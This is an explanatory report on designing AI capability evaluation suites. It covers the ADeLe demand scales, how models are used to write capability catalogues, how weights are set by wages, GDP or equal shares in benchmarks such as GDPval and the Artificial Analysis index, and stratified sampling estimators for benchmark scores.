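The faculties describe kinds of ability, but a builder also needs to know how much of each ability a task requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) develops scales for this in a system called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The scales grew out of a list of 14 abilities in the OECD chapter by Hernández-Orallo, who is also a co-author of this paper.

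ADeLe has 18 dimensions. Eleven are general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five are areas of knowledge: natural, social, applied and formal sciences, and everyday knowledge. The last two, atypicality (how unusual the task is) and volume (how much there is to do), make tasks harder without demanding more ability or knowledge. For example, ten easy additions have more volume than one but don't require better arithmetic. A further measure, unguessability, is how hard it is to get the answer by luck.

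Each dimension runs from level 0, for tasks that don't need it, to 5+. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10<sup>l−1</sup> can solve a task at level l, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The levels are meant to be comparable across dimensions, though Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated them against real populations. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, quotes examples from the rubric for spatial reasoning. Copying text is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.

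The language model GPT-4o labels a task on one dimension at a time. It reads the task and the dimension's rubric, which has three examples for each level, and returns a level. Zhou and colleagues used it to label 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which took 289,944 annotations. They checked its labels for 50 questions per dimension against a consensus of human annotators. Agreement averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every dimension, on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. However, the annotators were five of the paper's authors, so the check doesn't show how well outsiders would understand the rubrics.

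The labels show what a benchmark demands, which can differ from what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues consider a benchmark sensitive to a dimension if its questions have an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, and specific if the average is below 2 on every dimension outside its stated purpose. No benchmark did well on both criteria. For example, MedCalcBench is presented as a test of medical calculation, but it was sensitive only to attention and scanning, which the system needs to find the right figures in a long patient note.

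In a later note, the ADeLe Team compared the dimensions that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those they are sensitive to. The overlap, as a share of all the dimensions on either list, was 40% for the best benchmark and zero for nine others. These figures depend partly on the thresholds. For example, a benchmark made up entirely of very hard logic puzzles at level 4 would fail the test of sensitivity to logic, because the standard deviation of its levels would be zero.

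Zhou and colleagues use the same levels to describe AI systems. For each level of a dimension, they calculate the system's success rate on the questions at that level that have no higher level on any other dimension. They then fit a curve through these rates and define the system's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Ability depends much less than an average score does on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If the benchmark contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

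The scales also help predict success on new tasks. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict success from only a question's 18 levels and its unguessability. They measured how often the classifier gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the questions' text did equally well on familiar kinds of questions, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and even lower on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the dimensions capture something general. But part of the accuracy comes from volume, atypicality and unguessability, so the result doesn't show that all the cognitive dimensions are correct.

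The choice of dimensions seems to matter somewhat. Zhou and colleagues also tried two simpler classifications, one by type of request and one by educational goal, and both predicted less well. The ADeLe Team still writes that the initial list is "not that relevant" as long as researchers test its predictions and keep the dimensions that help. Zhou and colleagues chose their dimensions in advance because statistical methods that extract abilities from scores give unstable results. According to the ADeLe Team, studies using these methods on language models have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and benchmarks. The methods also can't detect an ability that every model in a study has to the same degree. But choosing dimensions by judgement can introduce cultural bias, and Zhou and colleagues accept in the paper's supplement that all such lists are "culture-laden".

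ADeLe needs an update for current systems. It covers only text and has no scale for navigation or for using tools over many steps. The Policy Lab's analysis of 21 models found that at least one had passed level 5 on every dimension. The collection has no questions above that level, so scores for the best models are extrapolations. The same analysis describes a problem with uneven abilities. A system with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, and the method will count the failure against the system's formal science ability.

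The 16,108 questions are also biased towards tasks that are easy to mark. Zhou and colleagues drew them from benchmarks published in 2024 and excluded tasks with long answers or several valid answers, because a language model had to mark the results. A builder can apply the rubrics to any text task, but sampling from the existing questions would reproduce this bias.

### Lists written by language models

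Writing a catalogue by hand takes a long time, so some researchers have a language model do it. ACE (Active learning for Capability Evaluation, 2025) uses a leading model to divide a subject into narrow capabilities and write tasks for each. For mathematics it produced 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks, or about 27 tasks per capability. ACE can also estimate a system's performance from a subset of the capabilities. *Automated Capability Discovery via Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune) describes a related system in which one model proposes tasks to probe another model, or itself.

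A model asked to list areas of mathematics may favor the ones it handles best, because some topics appear far more often than others in its training data. If the model also writes the answers, it will have trouble producing sound tasks on topics it handles poorly, and any filter for faulty tasks will remove more of those tasks. The resulting suite would cover the model's strong areas thoroughly but have few tasks in the areas where failures are most likely.

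The ACE paper reports that its generated list covered 94% of the mathematical skills that Wikipedia defines. This result is useful, but it is a weak test of whether a model's list leaves out important topics. Language models train on Wikipedia, so a topic missing from Wikipedia may well be missing from the generated list too. Mathematics is also unusually easy to list because textbooks and courses largely agree on its parts, so the figure gives little idea of how well a model would list the tasks of a hospital manager.

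A stronger check would use a list compiled independently of the model and its training text, such as a random sample of private work records or duties that practitioners write down over a month. Checkers would draw entries from that list and look for each one in the generated catalogue. If they draw 200 entries and find no match for 12, coverage is 94%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. They should also look at where the gaps are. If 40 of the 200 entries concern geometry and all 12 unmatched entries are among them, coverage is 70% in geometry and 100% elsewhere. Having a second language model write the outside list would take less effort but be less convincing, because models train on much of the same text and probably have many of the same gaps.

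Another check can detect whether the tasks favour the model that wrote them. Two models each write a suite from the same catalogue, then take both suites. Suppose model A scores 80% on its own suite and 70% on B's, while model B scores 72% on A's suite and 75% on its own. A's suite is then 10 points easier than B's for A, but 3 points harder for B. Overall differences in suite difficulty or model ability can't explain this 13-point gap, so it suggests that each model does better on tasks it wrote. This check wouldn't reveal skills that both models left out.

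### Sampling abilities or sampling whole tasks

Burnell and colleagues, like Elliott, recommend testing both single abilities and whole tasks. They would use tests of whole tasks to decide whether to deploy a system and to predict its economic effects, and tests of single abilities to diagnose and improve it.

Success on one task can be a poor guide to success on another that looks similar. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of board games: computers overtook the best chess players in the late 1990s but needed about 20 more years to do the same in Go. He therefore prefers to evaluate abilities. But ability scores don't simply add up to task performance, because a strong ability may not make up for a weak one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the ADeLe paper, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability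 of 2.25 is above the average demand of 1.25, but it will probably fail because the task requires level 4 in the second ability and the system is only at level 2.

Builders can combine the two approaches by drawing tasks from a catalogue of work and labelling each with the abilities it needs. Zhou and colleagues credit Tolan and colleagues with an early version, which recorded whether tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks required each of 14 abilities. ADeLe's levels also show how much of each ability a task requires. Builders can only label tasks after specifying them, because the reasoning needed to draft a lease, for example, depends on the lease.

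In the four-domain example, the last two columns give invented shares of tasks in each domain that need at least level 3 of an ability.

| Domain | Importance weight | Share of easily collected tasks | Needs modelling of other minds | Needs quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 70% | 5% | 60% |
| Management | 50% | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Science | 15% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Law | 25% | 5% | 40% | 10% |

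With the importance weights, 42% of the suite requires a good understanding of other people's minds and 30.5% requires quantitative reasoning. With the convenience mix, the figures are 15.5% and 53.5%. The convenience mix's imbalance between kinds of work also skews which abilities the suite tests, even though nobody chose the tasks by ability.

The labels can also reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the domain shares. Suppose management has a weight of 50% and a builder draws 50 management tasks out of 100, but only five of them need much understanding of other people, because spreadsheet exercises are easier to mark. The builder can replace some of the spreadsheet exercises with tasks about, say, a dispute between two employees, without changing management's weight.

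### How splitting a branch changes its weight

When every branch gets an equal share, the weights depend on how the compilers divided the catalogue, as the split of software in the four-domain example showed. If a catalogue has k branches and its compilers split one of them into m, that subject's share rises from 1/k to m/(k + m − 1). For example, Fang and colleagues have separate domains for the meaning of language and its use in social context, which gives language 14.3% of an equally weighted total, whereas a single language domain would be one of 13 branches and get 7.7%.

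The effect can be large, as it is for world knowledge. Burnell and colleagues make it one of the five parts of memory, which is one of their ten faculties. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators have nine domains, one of which combines knowledge, learning and memory. ADeLe has five scales for knowledge. The table gives every branch an equal share, divided equally among its parts. The last column is the total score for a hypothetical model that succeeds on 90% of knowledge tasks and 50% of all others.

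| Catalogue | Place of world knowledge | Share of the total | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | One of five parts of one of ten faculties | 2.0% | 50.8% |
| OECD | One of three parts of one of nine domains | 3.7% | 51.5% |
| ADeLe, with knowledge merged | One of 14 scales | 7.1% | 52.9% |
| ADeLe as published | Five of 18 scales | 27.8% | 61.1% |

The model's score varies by more than 10 points between rows, although its success rates are the same and the branches are weighted equally in every row. Burnell and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting profiles, but averaging a profile into one number reintroduces the problem.

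Zhou and colleagues treat two capabilities as distinct if many tasks could require a high level of one but not the other. This is a sensible way to decide what to measure separately, but it doesn't settle how much each capability should count. Knowledge of tax law and knowledge of plant diseases would pass the test, as would hundreds of other specialities, and knowledge would then fill nearly the whole catalogue.

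Builders can limit the effect by giving each top-level branch a fixed weight and dividing that weight among its parts. Knowledge would then have the same total influence whether it was split into five parts or fifty. Builders would still have to decide how much weight to give knowledge.

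## How is importance turned into weights?

Builders who give each branch of a catalogue a fixed weight need a basis for choosing it. They can use employment, total pay, the time people spend on the work, records of how people use AI, or expert judgement. They can also weight every branch equally.

Weighting by employment favours large occupations, whatever they pay. Total pay, which is employment multiplied by average pay, favours work that employers value highly. The table shows how employment and total pay are divided among the three job families that Wang and colleagues compare.

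| Job family | Share by employment | Share by total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 53% | 32% |
| Management | 32% | 48% |
| Computer and mathematical | 15% | 20% |

The top two families swap ranks between the two measures. Computer and mathematical work ranks last on both, but it would probably rank first by actual use, because software development accounted for nearly half of agents' actions in the Anthropic analysis cited earlier.

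Time spent seems the natural way to weight duties within a job, but good data on it are scarce. O\*NET's frequency scale records how often workers perform a duty, not how long it takes, and an hourly duty may take only a minute. Records of AI use are detailed and current, but they over-represent work that AI already does well.

Experts can take account of work that has no price or doesn't exist yet, though the answer depends on which experts one asks. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis left government, real estate and insurance out of GDPx, its test of long professional tasks, because it expects early AI revenue to come from other fields. Government and real estate are the two largest sectors in GDPval, which OpenAI built from national economic statistics. (Suites for dangerous capabilities weight harms by severity, as a later section explains.)

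### Economic size in GDPval

GDPval tests whether AI systems can produce documents, spreadsheets and other work products as well as experienced professionals do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose the occupations and tasks:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together these made up about 76% of GDP.
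2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and multiplied employment by average pay to get the occupation's total wages.
3. They had GPT-4o label each of an occupation's O\*NET duties as digital or not. A duty's weight was the average of its relevance, importance and frequency, each divided by the maximum. For example, a duty with a relevance of 90%, an importance of 4 out of 5 and a frequency of 3.5 out of 7 would get (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.73. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital duties had at least 60% of the total weight.
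4. In each sector they chose the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Retail has only four, presumably because no others passed the threshold, so there are 44 in all.
5. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation from their own work, which gives 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published five per occupation, or 220.

Experts in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

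The fourth step ranks occupations by total wages, not by pay per person, so customer service representatives qualify because there are so many of them. Once an occupation is selected, its total wages don't affect its weight. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, so each counts for 1/44, or 2.3%, of a plain average. General and operations managers earn a combined $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but both occupations have the same weight. Concierges are included because they are the fifth-largest digital occupation in real estate. The sixth-largest in professional services could have total wages of $100 billion and still be left out.

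The table compares three ways of weighting the nine sectors. The last column uses the total wages that Patwardhan and colleagues list for the chosen occupations. Their wage figures omit film and video editors.

| Sector | By GDP | By number of tasks | By wages of chosen occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 18.2% | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Government | 14.9% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| Manufacturing | 13.2% | 11.4% | 6.6% |
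| Professional services | 10.7% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| Health care | 10.0% | 11.4% | 19.6% |
| Finance | 9.8% | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| Retail | 8.3% | 9.1% | 19.5% |
| Wholesale | 7.7% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Information | 7.1% | 11.4% | 1.1% |

Real estate ranks first by GDP but eighth by wages. Much of its output is rent, including the rent that national accounts attribute to people who live in their own homes, and rent takes little paid work. Retail ranks high by wages because the whole national wage bill for general and operations managers is counted under retail, where it makes up 82% of the total. These managers work in every industry, but retail employs the most of them.

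Weighting tasks by wages may or may not change a model's score much. Suppose a model matches professionals on 80% of tasks in three sectors and 50% in the other six.

| Sectors where the model reaches 80% | Score with equal occupations | Score with wage weights |
|---|---|---|
| Government, retail, wholesale | 59.5% | 59.6% |
| Government, real estate, information | 60.2% | 52.1% |
| Professional services, health care, retail | 59.5% | 69.2% |

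The first row lists the sectors that Patwardhan and colleagues give as examples of where the best models of 2025 came close to professionals. The score hardly changes, because retail gains about as much weight as government and wholesale together lose. In the other two rows, the model is strong in sectors that either all lose weight or all gain it, and the score changes by 8 to 10 points.

Wage weights would also make scores on the public set much less precise. General and operations managers would get 16% of the total weight, spread over five tasks, so a single faulty task could move the score by 3 points. If the tasks are otherwise equally informative, the 220 tasks would give about the same precision as 80 evenly weighted ones. Builders who want wage weights should therefore draw more tasks from the largest occupations.

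An occupation's total wages also pay for work that GDPval doesn't test. Registered nurses passed the 60% threshold and have the second-highest total wages of the 44 occupations, at $323 billion, but part of that pays for physical care. Multiplying each occupation's wages by its digital share would be a reasonable correction, though it would depend on GPT-4o's labels.

Weighting each task by its own value would be worse. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. In the full set, the median task costs $147, the mean is $391, and the most expensive task costs $32,029. If weights were proportional to cost, that one task would get 6% of the total weight.

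GDPval gives each occupation the same number of tasks, so software developers have only 2.3% of the tasks even though they earn 8% of the listed wages. By contrast, computer work makes up 45% of the examples in the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Current GDPval results

In the 2025 paper, graders judged the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, ranks current models on OpenAI's tasks in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* by comparing their work with each other's. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale,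 a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

These ratings don't measure how often a model matches a professional, since no professional takes part. OpenAI also has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in areas such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra.

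### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) weights abilities instead of occupations. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains of ability come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score.

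The stated reason for equal weights is "to prioritize breadth and cover major areas of cognition". A system shouldn't be able to score well by excelling only in the few areas its developers train for. The table shows each model's result in each domain as a percentage of that domain's maximum.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
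| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now old. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two scores, so the total for a current model is unclear.

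Equal weights favor breadth only as a particular list of domains defines it. Three of the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues concern memory, so memory gets 30% of the total weight and vision gets 10%. Burnell and colleagues made memory one of their ten faculties. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined the three memory domains into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 65% and GPT-4 about 29%. The theory gives a reason to separate the memory domains, since people's scores on them differ, but not a reason to count each as much as mathematics.

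The average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage a critical deficit, but GPT-5 scores zero on it and loses only 10 points overall. If storage had a weight of 20% and the other domains' weights shrank in proportion, GPT-5 would score 51%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, would give it zero. A zero seems too harsh for a model that improved so much on its predecessor, though it fits the view that a mind unable to retain anything new is not generally intelligent.

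The choice of weights doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under the definition, because that requires full marks in every domain, which comes to 100% under any set of positive weights. The weights only affect how far from AGI a system appears to be. This matters because readers are likely to treat a rise from 27% to 57% as progress over a known distance.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

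Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Version 5, launched on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), has four categories worth 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The company publishes the weights and numbers of tasks in its methodology.

| Category | Test | What models do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 15% |
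| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business applications | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work at a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at a command line | 70 | 15% |
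| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research problems in physics | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without making them up | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The number of tasks doesn't determine a test's weight here. One CritPt problem counts for as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions.

The round 25% weights presumably reflect judgement rather than measurement. Coding's weight is far higher than the 3.4% share of US workers in computer and mathematical jobs, but lower than coding's share of agents' actions. Coding probably makes up more than 25% of the index in practice, because the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science also require command-line work.

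The category weights have changed within a year. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that they were equal in January 2026. By the autumn, the weights were 30% for agents, 20% for coding, 30% for general and 20% for scientific reasoning, according to The Code, a newsletter that reprinted the company's announcement. The October version made the weights equal again and replaced agents with knowledge work. GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test in June, at 20%, but is no longer in the index.

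Importance is only one reason for such changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a set of science questions in September because it was saturated, meaning leading models solved nearly all of it. The company also gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on, and these tests now make up 60% of the index. That is sensible, but it means a weight partly reflects how much the company trusts a test, not only how much the work matters.

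The revisions can change conclusions about the whole field. When version 5 came out, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) widened from 3 points to 12. Version 5 removed GDPval-AA, a test on which that open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is within 10 Elo points of first place. The removal may explain part of the wider gap, but several other tests changed at the same time.

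### Stated and effective weights

A component's influence on a ranking depends on both its stated weight and how much scores on it differ, as the dean example in the first section showed. Here are three invented models scored on four categories, each weighted at 25%.

| Model | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 55.0 |
| B | 61 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 56.5 |
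| C | 59 | 60 | 66 | 51 | 59.0 |

Knowledge work has a quarter of the stated weight but almost no effect on the ranking. C stays first and A last whether knowledge work is removed or raised to 40% with the other categories at 20% each. The ranking depends mostly on science because its scores span 36 points. With science at 10% and the other categories at 30% each, the ranking reverses, with A at 60.0, B at 58.8 and C at 57.6.

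The general formula is short. Let T be the total, x<sub>i</sub> a model's score on component i, and w<sub>i</sub> the stated weight. Across a group of models, the component's share of the variation in the total is

w<sub>i</sub> × Cov(x<sub>i</sub>, T) / Var(T).

The shares add up to 1. The covariance is large when scores on the component vary widely and models that do well on it also have high totals. A component on which all models score the same has zero covariance, so its effective weight is zero whatever its stated weight.

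Even if all components vary equally, the correlations between them affect how much each contributes to the variation in the total. Suppose three tests each have a weight of one third and the same variance. Two are programming tests with a correlation of 0.8, and the third is a legal test uncorrelated with either. Each programming test then accounts for 39% of the variation in the total, and the legal test for only 22%, because the two programming scores tend to rise and fall together. A later section on redundancy covers this problem.

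*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli) uses a related measure of a component's influence, which is how much of the variation in the total would disappear, on average, if the component's value were known. It applies this measure to indices such as the Human Development Index and to university league tables, and finds that stated and effective weights often differ greatly. It also finds that, because components are correlated, often no set of non-negative weights can give them the intended influence.

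GDPx gives its eleven fields equal weight, or 9.1% each. But every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report on a Turkish technology site, so law had no influence on the ranking. Finance had very little, since only one model scored above zero there. A suite can thus have the right weights for two major professions and still rank models almost entirely on other work. Similarly, in the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5, the two models have identical scores in long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed, so 30% of the stated weight contributed nothing to the 30-point difference.

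The choice of scale also changes effective weights. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. At the stated weight of 15%, a lead of 133 Elo points then adds one point to the Intelligence Index, which was the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at its launch. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add two points with no change in the stated weight.

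It is usually better to leave the scores as they are and publish the effective weights next to the stated ones than to rescale every component so that models' scores have the same spread. In the three-model example, rescaling would make a 2-point difference in knowledge work count as much as a 36-point difference in science, even though 2 points could easily be chance. It would also make each model's score depend on the other models in the group, so adding one weak model could change the other scores. If the suite is for ranking and an important component has almost no effective weight, builders can look for tasks in that domain that separate the models better.

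### Equal, measured or several sets of weights?

Equal weights are easy to explain, need no data, and leave an evaluator little room to favour one model once the domains are fixed. They suit a suite like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes abilities such as working memory that have no market price to base weights on. But someone still has to choose the domains, and that choice can have the same effect as unequal weights. In GDPval, weighting occupations equally would make concierges as important as registered nurses, which is hard to defend as neutral if the aim is to forecast economic effects.

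Measured weights make it clear what the overall score represents. With wage weights and enough tasks, a GDPval score could estimate the share of paid digital work, by value, on which a model matches a professional. With equal weights, the score is an average across 44 occupations that nobody would otherwise group together. An economist could use the wage-weighted estimate, and anyone who doubted a weight could check the wage data.

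The available data only approximate importance. Pay data undervalue unpaid care, and GDP includes rents. The data also change as AI spreads. If AI made translation very cheap, translators' total pay would fall, and translation would lose weight just as AI became good at it. Price statisticians deal with a similar problem by keeping a base year's weights for some time, and suite builders could do the same. This would keep the weights from shifting, but suite builders would still have to choose whether to base them on pay, employment or use.

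Publishing several sets of weights avoids that choice. Artificial Analysis does something like this with six indices for fields such as law, finance and health care. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, the company derives the skills for each field from O\*NET and weights them by how often they occur in that field. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 led all six indices, but the order below the top models varied considerably by field, so a buyer could trust the first place more than the fourth.

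The drawback is that developers will quote whichever set puts their own model first. On GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%, but leaving out cybersecurity, biology and alignment puts GPT-6 Astra first. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held both models back in those fields. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing the models' underlying abilities, but not for a customer who needs help with biology and will face the same filters.

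A good compromise is to publish two or three sets of weights, each for a stated purpose, and to name the main set before testing any models. For a suite about work, the sets might be based on total pay, employment and equal shares. A later section uses random weights to test how much rankings depend on the choice of weights.

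## How are the tasks drawn?

Builders who have a catalogue and a set of weights can draw the tasks at random. This stops them from favouring tasks that are easy to collect and lets them calculate how far the result may be from the truth. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Divide the catalogue into strata. These can be whole domains or finer groups, such as easy and hard legal work.
2. Fix the total number of tasks, n, based on the budget and the precision required.
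3. Allocate the total among the strata. Each stratum needs at least two tasks, because a single result gives no idea of how much results vary.
4. Draw entries at random within each stratum, and publish the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random draw) so that others can repeat it.
5. Build a task for each entry, or find one in an existing benchmark.
6. Record each entry's inclusion probability, which is the chance that the draw would select it. If builders draw 50 of 400 legal entries, each has a probability of 50/400 = 0.125.
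7. Run the system on the tasks and estimate its score with the formulas below.

Statisticians call this a probability sample, in which every entry has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends such samples and notes that benchmark builders can easily obtain one, since they choose the tasks themselves. Records of deployed systems are harder to use, because human graders often see a conversation only after a complaint or an automatic flag. The paper's experiments imitated this by selecting rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, which produced a bias as large as that of a typical opt-in online survey. If failures were twice as likely as successes to enter the sample, the model from the four-domain example would appear to succeed on 36% of tasks instead of 53%.

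### Estimating the score

Let W<sub>h</sub> be the importance weight of stratum h, n<sub>h</sub> the number of tasks drawn from it, and ȳ<sub>h</sub> the system's average score on those tasks. The stratified estimate of the total score is

θ̂ = Σ W<sub>h</sub> ȳ<sub>h</sub>.

Its variance measures how much the estimate would change from one random draw to another:

Var(θ̂) = Σ W<sub>h</sub>² × (S<sub>h</sub>² / n<sub>h</sub>) × (1 − n<sub>h</sub>/N<sub>h</sub>).

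Here S<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of the scores within the stratum, and N<sub>h</sub> is the number of entries in it. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) shows that when each task is scored only as right or wrong, S<sub>h</sub>² is almost exactly p<sub>h</sub>(1 − p<sub>h</sub>), where p<sub>h</sub> is the success rate. S<sub>h</sub> is therefore 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.3 at 90%.

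The last factor in the variance reduces the error when builders draw a large part of a stratum. Leaving it out is safer for a suite built from a catalogue, because an entry such as drafting leases could become thousands of different tasks. Even a builder who drew every entry would have only a small sample of the possible tasks.

Entries in the same stratum can also have different chances of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator handles any set of inclusion probabilities:

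θ̂ = Σ ω<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> / π<sub>i</sub>,

where the sum runs over the tasks in the sample, y<sub>i</sub> is the score on task i, π<sub>i</sub> is its entry's inclusion probability, and ω<sub>i</sub> is the share of the total that the entry should have. Dividing by π<sub>i</sub> lets each task stand in for similar entries that the draw missed. If 400 legal entries share a weight of 25%, each has ω = 0.25/400 = 0.000625. With an inclusion probability of 0.125, each task in the sample counts for 0.000625/0.125 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the total. The stratified formula gives the same figure, since 50 tasks share 25%. The two estimators are identical whenever all entries in a stratum have the same chance and the same ω.

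The more general form is useful when builders draw duties in proportion to O\*NET's importance ratings, so that a duty rated 4 is twice as likely to be drawn as one rated 2. If the score should also weight duties by importance, ω and π are both proportional to the rating, which cancels out. Every task drawn from the stratum then counts equally, and multiplying the scores by the ratings would count importance twice.

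The stratified estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many random draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* for any division into strata and any allocation that gives each stratum at least one task. Every task in a stratum has the same chance of selection, so the sample's expected average equals the stratum's true average, and the weighted sum of the sample averages is also right on average. The allocation therefore affects only the estimate's precision.

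### Dividing 200 tasks among four domains

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the tasks equal to its weight. Neyman allocation makes n<sub>h</sub> proportional to W<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>, so strata with large weights and variable results get more tasks. Square-root allocation makes n<sub>h</sub> proportional to the square root of the weight, and equal allocation ignores the weights. The table applies these rules to the four-domain example and adds a convenience sample that builders correct by reweighting. Standard errors are in percentage points.

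| Allocation | Tasks (software / management / science / law) | Standard error of the total | Least precise domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 / 100 / 30 / 50 | 3.4 | 8.9 (science) |
| Neyman | 13 / 105 / 31 / 51 | 3.4 | 8.8 (science) |
| Square-root | 33 / 74 / 41 / 52 | 3.6 | 7.7 (science) |
| Equal | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 4.1 | 7.1 (management) |
| Reweighted convenience sample | 140 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 6.2 | 15.5 (law) |

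All five estimates are centred on the correct total of 53%, if the convenience sample is random within each domain. Without reweighting, the convenience sample's estimate would have a standard error of only 2.6 points but would be centred on about 78.5%.

Neyman allocation gives the smallest possible standard error, but here that is only 0.03 points lower than with proportional allocation. The gain is small because the standard deviation of right-or-wrong results falls only from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.4 at 20% or 80%. Only software, at 0.3, differs much from the other domains, and it has a tenth of the weight. The gain would be larger if the model succeeded on 98% of management tasks, because management makes up half the total and its results would then hardly vary. Neyman allocation would move most of the management tasks to other domains and cut the standard error from 2.4 to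 2.1 points.

Even then, the best allocation for one model might be poor for another. A weaker model could succeed on only half of the same management tasks, and measuring its score precisely would take many more of them. Proportional allocation is a sensible default for a suite that will test many models, including some that don't exist yet.

The cost of tasks can matter more than their variability. For unequal costs, *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) makes n<sub>h</sub> proportional to W<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>/√c<sub>h</sub>, where c<sub>h</sub> is the cost of one task. If a legal task costs four times as much as a software task, builders should draw half as many legal tasks as under the ordinary Neyman rule. Without a rule, people would likely cut the number much further.

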